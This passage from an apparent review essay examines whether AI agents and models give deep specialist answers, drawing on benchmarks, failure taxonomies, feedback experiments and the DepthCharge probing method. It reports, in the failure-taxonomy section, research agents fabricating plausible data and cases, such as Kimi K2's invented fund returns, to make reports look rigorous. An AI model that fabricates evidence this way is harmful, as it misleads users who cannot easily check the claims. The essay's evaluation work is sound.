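A team at the Chinese phone maker OPPO sorted such failures into 14 types in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), using about 1,000 reports from agents available that year. Five language models from different developers read records from nine agents and proposed labels for what had gone wrong. The team merged these labels into 51 concepts, then grouped the concepts into the final types. Over three rounds, three experts independently labelled samples of the records, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions.

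| Stage | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | 28.1% | Lack of analytical depth (11.1%), misunderstood request (10.6%), rigid plan (5.6%), narrow scope (0.9%) |
| Retrieval | 33.1% | Too little information gathered (16.3%), no checking of sources (8.7%), inconsistent use of several sources (2.9%), no distinction between strong and weak sources (2.9%), poor use of information found (2.3%) |
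| Writing | 38.8% | Strategic content fabrication (19.0%), wrong style or format (10.7%), lack of rigour (4.3%), padding (2.5%), poor structure (2.3%) |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different totals, over 39% for writing and over 32% for retrieval. To check its 14 failure types, the team examined 36 records from two agents it had held back and found no failure that needed a new type. Four experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash also classified the two agents' failures. Their agreement averaged 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This agreement is high, but it covers only the three stages, so it is less clear how reliably anyone can tell the 14 types apart.

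Only 11% of the failures are labelled "lack of analytical depth", but several other types also make a report shallow. In one case, an agent had to estimate the market for the carbon strips that carry current to metro trains. It assumed that operators replace them every 100,000 kilometres, a figure from a report on high-speed railways, even though it had found and cited a newer paper on wear in the Guangzhou metro. The OPPO team classes this as poor use of information. A specialist would say the agent ignored the conditions under which the figure holds.

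The most common failure, strategic content fabrication, means inventing plausible methods, data or cases to make a report look rigorous. When asked to compare three investors, including Duan Yongping, Kimi K2 wrote that his family fund had an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. It also described how he built a $60 million holding in Apple within six weeks. The team thinks these details were probably invented, because a private investor's results are not generally public. The details look like expertise because they are as precise as the figures in the specialist vitamin D answer, and a reader can tell the difference only by looking them up.

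The word "strategic" suggests an intention that a report cannot show. Some of the tasks also encouraged fabrication. One asked for interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that can only search and write cannot conduct. It could admit this or make something up, and models that have learned to follow instructions may well make something up. The 19% rate may therefore be too high for ordinary research questions. Fabrication also tended to occur when agents failed to gather enough information, so better searching might prevent some of it.

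The models that proposed the labels could also misclassify true statements as inventions. The paper includes an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly describes "Obsidian Bases", a feature of the note-taking program Obsidian, as an agent's invention. Obsidian released the feature in 2025, probably too late for Gemini's training data. The experts may have caught other mistakes of this kind, but they labelled only samples.

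### Writing for a specialist

An agent with good sources must also judge how much its reader already knows. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested whether models can adjust an answer for different readers. They took expert-written reports on 98 scientific questions and had models rewrite each report for five levels of reader, from a college student to a senior researcher. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words, and information as the number of separate facts, as counted by GPT-4.1.

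A model succeeded on a question if the measure rose from each level to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking did best on jargon, succeeding on 46% of the questions, but it succeeded on only 33% for information. Jargon, information and length all rose on 17%. GPT-5.1 succeeded on 5% for jargon and 32% for information. Length rose much more often, on 77–100% of questions depending on the model.

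These results are less poor than they look, because a measure that went up or down at random would rise four times in a row only about 6% of the time. The models also did better when the levels ran from a child to an expert. They mainly struggled to tell advanced readers apart. When GPT-5.1 wrote for a senior researcher instead of a postdoctoral researcher, it used more jargon in only 28% of cases but included more facts in 78%.

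A report's technical vocabulary can thus increase while its information decreases, or the reverse, and neither is the same as depth. A rewriter can swap plain words for technical ones without adding anything a specialist could use. It can also restore facts that a simpler version left out, but it can't supply evidence missing from the original report without doing more research. Counting facts also doesn't measure whether a report explains which ones matter.

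Telling a model that the reader is a specialist might still help by changing what it includes. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes experts as wanting dense answers that start with the conclusion and use technical terms without explaining them. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) instructs an assistant to offer such users deeper knowledge of the field, use more jargon where appropriate, and be succinct. These instructions change three things at once, and the request for brevity may remove some of the detail that the request for depth adds.

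People seem to like answers written for their level. In *ExPerT* (2026), users rated answers that took account of their self-reported expertise as more satisfying than standard ones. This held at every level of expertise, although the expert group supplied only 25 ratings. An answer could get a higher rating by leaving out the basics, even if it says nothing new. *Remembered as Brief* cites a finding that is closer to a test of depth: models gave physicians more complete answers than they gave laypeople.

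Many users instead tell the model that it is an expert. *Principled Personas* (2025) has a useful design for testing this, with increasingly specific roles. For a question about what elephants think of humans, the model is told that it is an expert in biology, then in zoology, then in elephants. But the test uses questions whose answers can be marked, such as multiple-choice and mathematics problems, and a correct answer to one of those needn't be deep. To test depth, researchers could vary only the role, or only the description of the reader, and have specialists grade answers to open research questions without knowing which prompt produced them.

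Instructions about what an answer should contain have produced modest gains. Cohen and colleagues asked a small model for its most informative answer, and Zyskind told models to state their judgement first. A researcher who asks for starting levels, doses and the strongest objection will probably get a deeper answer than one who only mentions having a doctorate, but that researcher already knows what a deep answer should contain.

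### More searching, more steps, more agents

The best evidence that search helps is still that human experts preferred GPT-4o's answers far more often when it used OpenScholar's search. The evidence is less clear on whether more searching helps further. Among 12 systems in *LifeSearch* (2026), those that took more actions tended to score higher (correlation 0.76), but better models may simply take more actions. Hu and colleagues found a clear exception in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran nearly twice as many searches per short question as GPT-5 (15.6 against 8.8) but found the right paper only 38% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.

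Experiments that hold the agent fixed give a clearer answer. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a report and then expands it. When its developers forced it to take between 0 and 15 expansion steps, its scores for insight and comprehensiveness, assigned by a language model, rose by nearly 6 points and levelled off after about nine steps. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), going from three to five rounds of gathering evidence added about 12 sources, and going from five to ten added only 5 or 6 more. The reports improved on every quality except readability, though the experiment covered only ten questions.

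Changing the search system can help breadth more than depth. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8 Max with its developer's own web search and again with a fixed research procedure that searched a copy of Wikipedia. Breadth was 31.1 with the first set-up and 46.6 with the second. Depth, which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged by how far a report follows chains of related facts, rose only from 44.1 to 50.4. The comparison favours the second set-up because the criteria also came from Wikipedia.

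Dividing the work among several agents brings smaller gains than the full procedure's 15-point advantage might suggest. On subsets of two benchmarks, Meituan's team removed one part of its agent at a time, with language models as judges:

| Version of the agent | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 48.7 | 79.1 |
| Simpler planning, with one planner | 44.7 | 74.5 |
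| One researcher for the whole report | 45.6 | 78.5 |
| No editing | 48.6 | 78.0 |

Planning mattered most, but only up to a point. A fuller plan helps little if the research that follows doesn't carry it out. In a separate test, a round of criticism and revision raised the plan's coverage of the marking criteria from 60.5% to 63.1%, but the finished report's score fell slightly, from 85.1 to 84.3.

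Agents that ask questions may contribute more than agents that only share the writing. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system for reviewing scientific papers in which one agent checks a paper's claims by asking questions about it. The system's reviews beat those of a rival AI reviewer 85% of the time. That figure fell to 59% without the questioning agent, but only to 79% without the agent that reviews the literature. Barry Barish's mistake about the LIGO prototype similarly came to light when Collins asked about power recycling.

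### Follow-up questions

Asking an agent to look over its own report does little to improve it. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on three models. The agents wrote reports on 50 research tasks, then revised them after either a general request to reflect and improve or feedback about gaps in the research, such as too little attention to primary sources. GPT-5.2 marked every report against criteria written by experts. The table shows the combined scores for breadth and depth.

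| Model | First report | After reviewing itself | After feedback | After a second round of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.0 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 47.1 | 68.1 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.0 | 68.4 | 77.3 | 83.9 |

Self-review did help DeepSeek on this measure, but its scores for facts and citations fell, so its overall score hardly changed. Feedback raised the overall scores of all three models by 8 to 15 points. In one task, on detecting deepfakes, the first report surveyed the subject but gave little detail on specific methods or laws. After feedback on this, the revised report named the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and gave a figure for how much worse detectors perform outside the laboratory. Its score rose from 50 to 79.

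Feedback couldn't help when the agent failed to find the evidence. An agent asked about the finances of the exchange operator CME Group had used annual figures from other websites instead of the quarterly company filings it needed. After receiving feedback to use the filings, it reported that one essential figure was unavailable, and the calculations that depended on that figure failed. The revision also lost some correct figures, and the score fell from 14 to 10.

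These gains are probably close to the most a user could hope for, because the feedback came from another model that had seen which of the experts' criteria each report met and missed. That model was told not to repeat the criteria, but its feedback could still target the gaps. A specialist might give similar advice. Someone new to the subject would find that much harder, and is also least likely to notice that an answer is shallow.

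Revision can also damage parts of an answer that were already good. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five research agents to add or correct one point. The agents dealt with the request at least 90% of the time, but 24–39% of the points they had already covered became less complete or disappeared. Overall coverage usually fell, again as judged by a language model using criteria written by experts. Sabharwal and colleagues saw net gains in their first round because their feedback covered several large gaps, and filling those gaps outweighed similar losses.

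Both experiments had agents rewrite the whole report. In the second round of feedback, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its earlier citations and lost 24% of the criteria it had met, while DeepSeek kept 54% of its citations and lost 9% of the criteria. A researcher can avoid most of these losses by keeping the first report and asking for the missing part as a separate answer. Several of the superconductivity experts got better answers by asking follow-up questions, which left the earlier answer intact.

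## Do hard examinations measure depth?

Short-answer examinations are a much cheaper way to compare models on expert subjects than grading long reports. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *HLE-Verified* that people have cited results on one of these tests, Humanity's Last Exam, to support claims about how deeply models reason.

### Writing a question that is hard to guess or look up

Writing an obscure question is easier than showing that specialists can answer it and that someone with a search engine can't. GPQA shows this by comparing specialists with skilled people from outside the field. Specialists wrote its 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had PhDs in the relevant field, or were working towards them, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified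 afterwards. The people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than half an hour on average and could use the whole web.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 GPQA questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out, and later models have scored much higher.

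For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers also tried each proposed question on leading models, and sent human reviewers only the ones the models failed. The test has 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave 79 of the physics questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the team corrected faulty answer keys, the three models' answers were right 65% of the time.

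FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is closer to research. Mathematicians write new problems whose answers, often large numbers, are very hard to guess but easy for a program to check. A newer set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of questions that mathematicians have not solved, so there are no known answers to leak and no answer key that could be wrong. It includes only questions for which a program can check a proposed solution.

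### Wrong answers in the key

Removing the questions that models can answer keeps an examination hard, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong for 50 of them, and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes hardly any of the faulty ones, because a model that solves one correctly disagrees with the key and appears to fail. Unless a reviewer catches them, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240).

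Something like this seems to have happened to Humanity's Last Exam. Zhai's team at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions with outside experts. Only 668 passed unchanged. The team revised and approved another 1,143 and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain, some because the subject has no agreed way to settle the answer. Eight models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on the revised test, and 30–40 points higher on the questions where the wording or answer key had been wrong. If nearly all the improvement came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the test.

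That estimate may be too high. The team used models' attempts to find suspicious questions and suggest corrections, which could have biased the new answer keys towards the answers models tend to give, though human experts made the final decisions. Yeadon and colleagues, who work mainly in a university physics department, examined 99 physics questions closely and found a lower rate, with 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Even at that rate, a model that got everything right would score about 84%.

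One question the physicists discarded shows how a short-answer test can penalise depth. It involved Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives, and the answer depended on a maximum number of cycles that the question didn't give. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. An engineer who explained this and gave both results would have written the better answer, but might have got no mark for it.

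A solution can also reach the right answer and still contain a mistake. The three models wrote out their physics solutions in numbered steps, and 154 of the 237 solutions reached the right answer. Of those 154, 24 (16%) contained a false step, yet a marker who saw only the final answer would give them full marks. The team recorded the first false claim whether or not the result depended on it, so not all the mistakes mattered. The labels were also hard to agree on, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24.

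### Questions from historians' records

Examiners can also take questions from records that specialists keep for their own work, instead of inventing them. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues used the Seshat Global History Databank, which historians and archaeologists have been building since 2011. Their test has 36,000 data points on more than 600 past societies, with over 2,700 references. A question might be whether a particular society had writing in a particular period. The four options are present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, where "inferred" means that direct evidence is sparse or missing but indirect evidence supports one answer.

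In August 2024 the best of seven models, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 46.0% on balanced accuracy, against 25% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of four scores, each covering the questions that share one correct answer. "Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model that always said "present" would get 47% on plain accuracy but only (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25% on balanced accuracy. The Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry, *HiST-LLM*, uses plain accuracy, on which Llama 3.1 70B comes first with 53%. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's 46.0%, and it is only six points more than a model could get by giving the same answer every time.

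The models also had trouble when they didn't need to tell direct evidence from indirect. When Hauser and colleagues counted only the questions whose answer was a plain "present" or "absent", the best score was 63.2%, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo did worse on recent centuries than on prehistory, scoring 38.7% for 1500–2000 CE and 55.3% for 8000–6000 BCE. It also did worse on Oceania (38.0%) than on Latin America (49.2%).

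The paper concludes that models fall short of experts, but it judges this from the models' scores alone, since no historians took the test. It isn't obvious how well one historian would do. The test's 36,000 data points cover 600 societies, with about 60 questions on each, and someone who has spent a career on Roman Egypt may know very little about Hawaii. HiST-LLM measures breadth across agrarian history. The label "inferred" comes closest to testing depth, because choosing it correctly involves some weighing of evidence, but the model gets its mark for the label alone. Each Seshat record also includes a paragraph explaining the choice and citing sources. Asking models for that explanation and having historians compare it with the record would test depth much better.

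The 46% result is dated, since all seven models are at least two years old. Hauser hoped to test newer ones such as o3, according to the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where he works, but the Stanford entry still lists only the original seven. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (June 2026) found that nobody had systematically tested dedicated reasoning models on history. However, at least one other history test had already included newer models. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (April 2026), which draws on the Chinese imperial examinations, covers Gemini 3 Pro.

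Older results suggest that access to sources improves scores. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* describes 414 history questions in 29 languages, many of them based on manuscripts and images. GPT-4o with web search got 18.6% right, and an agent built on the same model got 28.5% with tools for reading scans, translating and searching archives. Willison (2025) similarly warns against confusing a model's memory for historical facts with its ability to work on documents that a historian supplies.

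### Knowing and guessing

On most examinations, a wrong answer costs no more than a blank, so a model should always guess. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also records how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

> hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

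Here is how it works for two invented models, each given 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| Model B | 30 | 14 | 56 | 14 / 70 = 20% |

Model B has a much lower rate than model A, but it gives more wrong answers. When model A answers, it is right 80 times out of 90 (89%), while model B is right only 30 times out of 44 (68%). The rate measures how well a model holds back when it doesn't know the answer, and a model that knows more has fewer chances to do so. A researcher would therefore also want to see the number of correct answers.

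The real rates differ widely. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November. Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A low rate is useful because the specific claims a model makes are less likely to be bluffs, but it doesn't mean the model will make many. A model could get its rate down to 4% by declining to answer nearly every obscure question, and in a long answer it can do the equivalent by leaving out details or making general statements instead. Admitting ignorance also differs from the fifth property of depth, a clear statement of what is unsettled. "I don't know VITAL's hazard ratio for colorectal cancer" describes a gap in the model's memory, whereas a model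 needs to know the field well to write "Nobody knows whether treating severe deficiency prevents disease."

### Models that prove theorems

This is surprising because models can do more than give short answers. In 2026 they settled famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

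The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) adds formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluids, and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

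Models that can do this can clearly sustain long specialist reasoning, so it is strange that they write an introductory paragraph when someone asks why vitamin D trials failed. The usual explanation is that developers have trained them heavily on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely. In one common version, the credit for an attempt is its mark (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the average mark. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

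Repeating this over many problems can teach a model to try different approaches, notice mistakes and start again, without anyone showing it how. But this training needs a program that can distinguish success from failure. A program can run code or compare a number with an answer key, and Lean can check a formal proof. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the proofs that impressed mathematicians this summer also came in a form that others could check independently. No program can similarly check the claim that confounding explains more of the vitamin D puzzle than dosing schedule does. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, the standard view is that this kind of training favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart.

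Mathematics also involves choosing and weighing. Someone looking for a proof has to decide which earlier results might help and which approach to give up, and a completely new construction is not routine. But a proof that uses the wrong lemma fails, which gives the model evidence of the bad choice. When an answer gives too much weight to a weak trial, it reads just as well as one that doesn't, and neither the model nor its training gets any signal that something is wrong.

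This kind of training also doesn't reward explaining a result well. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof, so people did at least some of the work of making it clear.

Some of the skill carries over to other kinds of work, but how much is an open question. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering also helps models recall Wikipedia facts, which have nothing to do with proofs. Better recall helps models make specific claims, the first property of depth, but it helps less with deciding which of the recalled facts belong in the answer.

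### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan took part in, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experiment gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to the web. The papers' authors, who are deep experts in the strictest sense, then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

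The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The best mark was for originality, where one paper scored 3 out of 4. The authors criticized unprincipled choices of data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and dense writing that made it hard to tell what mattered. The agents had proposed much the same directions as the original researchers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They also made shallow use of earlier literature.

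The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents added caveats and carried on, which suggests that their problem wasn't simply a failure to see what was wrong. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in its developer's own software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

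That is strong evidence of a gap, though it comes from two papers and from graders who knew that a machine had written them. A single round of rejections can't show whether the gap is growing. Better sources for that are groups that have tested models repeatedly, such as METR, a non-profit known for estimating the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker on challenges that needed strategic judgement.

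Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is in some tension with the Newsroom America report. If the rating is right, models' judgement is improving too, though from a lower starting point.

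Company data suggest that the gap between benchmark results and real work is widening. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's records and 41 times those in Google's. Between June and October, task lengths in OpenAI's records also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. But real work is not just harder to check than a benchmark. Its instructions are also vaguer, and colleagues know much of the context without having written it down. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

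The Remote Labor Index is the strongest evidence against the idea that progress is confined to work a program can check. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's, which no program can judge. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

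Research questions leave more open than freelance projects, where a client's brief settles what the work is for and often what it should look like. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a new test at Epoch AI.

Whether the gap is growing depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Scores on checkable tests cannot exceed 100%, so once models get close to that, the percentage gap can only shrink or stay the same. Task length has no upper limit, so on that scale the gap can widen even while models improve quickly at both kinds of work. There is stronger evidence for the simpler claim that models are better at work a program can check than at written answers, and are improving at both.

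### From a score to a written answer

A model that answers most hard physics questions correctly has stored a great deal of physics and can retrieve it, so if it gives a vague answer to another question in the same area, missing knowledge is probably not the reason. A low score on relevant questions is a warning that a model's answers may be shallow, because it can't weigh evidence it hasn't learned.

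But examiners do much of what a deep answer requires when they choose the question, include the conditions needed to solve it and, on GPQA, supply the right answer along with three wrong ones. The superconductivity systems did well on a question whose answer was a single number, but left out most of the expected evidence when answering an open question. An examination would also have missed GPT-6 Astra's reporting gap, because it would have recorded the model's correct yes-or-no judgements but not how rarely its ordinary answers stated them plainly.

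A longer answer also has more chances to contain an error. Kelly and colleagues tested models on elementary tasks in sets of four similar prompts. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts in a set right. Independent errors at that rate would produce most of that drop, since 0.97 to the power of four is 0.885. The tasks were simple and most of the errors involved images, so the exact figures don't transfer to specialist writing. But the same arithmetic applies to the separate claims in a long answer, and a specialist answer may depend on every one of them.

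Researchers could test how well examinations predict depth by ranking a dozen models by score, then having specialists grade the same models' written answers in the same subject without knowing which model wrote which. Examiners could also extend their existing questions by asking what the answer assumes and how it would change under a different assumption. The engineer who gave both results on the Basquin's law question would then get full marks.

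## How can a test follow one subject down until the model fails?

An examiner can find the limits of a student's knowledge by asking about whatever the student has just said, in more and more detail, until the answers go wrong. Sheppert (2026), in *DepthCharge*, automates this for language models. The program can question a model on any subject with enough published facts, and nobody has to write the questions in advance. It works in a loop:

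1. The program starts with several branches of a subject. For influenza, these might be its causes, symptoms and types.
2. For each branch, it finds a fact in a published source and turns that fact into a question.
3. The model answers, and a second model checks whether the answer contains the fact.
4. After a correct answer, the program picks a concept that the answer mentioned and asks about it. A model that mentions influenza viruses might next have to name the mutations that let them resist the drug Tamiflu.
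5. After a wrong answer, that line of questions ends.

The program asks 30 questions at every level, however many lines survive. If ten lines survive, each gets three questions, and if only one survives, it gets all 30. The questions become more specialised every three levels. Three formulas turn the answers into a score:

> accuracy at level d: A(d) = correct answers / questions asked
>
> cumulative survival: S(d) = A(1) × A(2) × … × A(d)
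>
> expected valid depth = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(D), where D is the last level reached

Testing stops when cumulative survival falls below 20%, or after level 15. Sheppert's worked example starts with only five lines. The model answers four of the five questions correctly, so survival is 0.80. It then answers two of the remaining four correctly, and one of the last two, so survival falls to 0.40 and then to 0.20. The expected valid depth is 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.40. Counting the levels passed on each line gives the same result. The model passes no levels on one line, one level on two lines, two levels on another and three on the last, which makes seven levels across five lines, an average of 1.40.

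### Five models in four fields

Sheppert tested five leading commercial models, which the paper doesn't name, for about $47 in total. Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised:

| Levels | Kind of knowledge | Source of the facts | Accuracy across the 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Common | Wikipedia summaries | 92–100% |
| 4–6 | Textbook | Full Wikipedia articles | 52–84% |
| 7–9 | Professional | Web search favouring guidelines and professional bodies | 17–77% |
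| 10–12 | Specialist | Peer-reviewed papers | Not reported separately |
| 13–15 | Recent research | Publications from the past two years | No run got this far |

These are the expected valid depths:

| Field | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 7.55 | 5.41 | 5.17 | 4.85 | 3.52 |
| Constitutional law | 6.49 | 4.16 | 5.22 | 6.94 | 3.62 |
| Ancient Rome | 4.96 | 5.36 | 4.79 | 5.24 | 4.07 |
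| Quantum computing | 5.33 | 5.06 | 6.06 | 6.21 | 3.45 |

Sheppert concludes that the best model depends on the field. Some of the differences in score are large enough to support this. For example, model D came well behind model A in medicine but ahead of it in quantum computing. Other differences are too small to mean much. Sheppert estimates a standard error of 0.3 for model A's score in medicine. If the other scores are equally uncertain, a gap of less than about 0.8 between two scores could easily be chance, so the four best models on ancient Rome are effectively tied.

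The exact scores also need checking. Model A's accuracy in medicine was 100% on common questions, 76% on textbook ones and 77% on professional ones. With those figures, the formula gives a score of about 5.6 by level 9. Even if every answer after level 9 was correct, the score would be only about 6 when the run ended at level 11, but the paper reports 7.55. Its error totals also disagree, with 361 errors when sorted by type of question and 428 when sorted by model. The code is public, so someone could settle this by rerunning it on named models.

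### What multiplication does to the scores

Sheppert points out that overall accuracy varied little between runs, from 73% to 87%, while expected valid depth more than doubled, and takes this as a sign that the test detects differences that average accuracy hides. But much of the spread comes from the formula. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time at every level and another is right 90% of the time:

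| | 80% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival at level 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survival at level 3 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Survival at level 5 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Survival at level 7 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Survival at level 15 | Below 0.20 since level 8 | 0.21 |
| Sum of survival while it is at least 0.20 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

A ten-point difference in accuracy more than doubles the score, even though neither model does worse on harder questions. Constant accuracies of 73% and 87% would give scores of about 2.1 and 5.2, a slightly larger ratio than the real one.

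Multiplication is reasonable here because someone who asks a series of follow-up questions may stop trusting a model at its first wrong answer, and expected valid depth estimates how long that takes. But accuracy at each level is easier to interpret as a measure of how specialised a model's knowledge is. Expected valid depth also depends on how many levels the tester puts in each tier. Model A scored 2.51 in medicine with one level per tier, 7.55 with three and 12.18 with five.

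Marking errors multiply too. A model that knew everything would score 15, but only 7.1 if the second model wrongly rejected a tenth of its answers. Sheppert had three models mark the same 100 answers, and all three agreed on 77 of them. The paper reports the same ranking with each marker, but 100 answers are only about five per run.

### Whose questions, and whose facts?

If a model answers 50% of 30 questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be about 17 points higher or lower. The paper gives 12 points in some places, but its table shows 33% to 67%. The margin is probably wider at deep levels, because 30 questions about two or three surviving lines are closely related, and a model that knows one answer is more likely to know the next.

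From level 7 onwards, the reference facts come from an automated web search, and no specialist checks them. An outdated reference would make an up-to-date answer look wrong. The program also marks an attempt as failed when the search finds no suitable fact, and such failed searches are more common on specialist subjects. The drop in accuracy at the professional levels therefore partly reflects how well the search worked. Even when the reference is sound, we can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it.

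Because each model's answers determine its next questions, different models take different tests. Sheppert argues that a model which mentions only what it knows well behaves as users would want. That is fair if the aim is to avoid false claims, but the test could reward shallow answers. The generic vitamin D answer mentions exercise and time outdoors, so the next questions might be about those. The specialist answer mentions the ViDA trial and severe deficiency, which would lead to much harder questions. The rules on sources limit the shallow model's advantage, since both models eventually face professional-level questions, but one may face them on sunlight and the other on trial design.

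All the questions ask for facts, with openings such as "What is" or "Name the", and Sheppert excludes subjects on which experts disagree. The program could ask what share of VITAL participants had low vitamin D, but not whether that share explains the trial's result.

### Defining an idea and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they define. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

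The paper's argument starts from how people misunderstand things. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku and will also get the definition wrong. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. More formally, treat an understanding of a concept as a rule, f, that sorts examples into valid and invalid, and call the correct rule f\*. A set of questions S is a keystone if

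> any rule f that a person might hold, and that agrees with f\* on every question in S, agrees with f\* everywhere

A model might follow a rule that no person would, one that agrees with f\* on S but not elsewhere. It would then pass an exam designed for people without the understanding the exam is supposed to detect.

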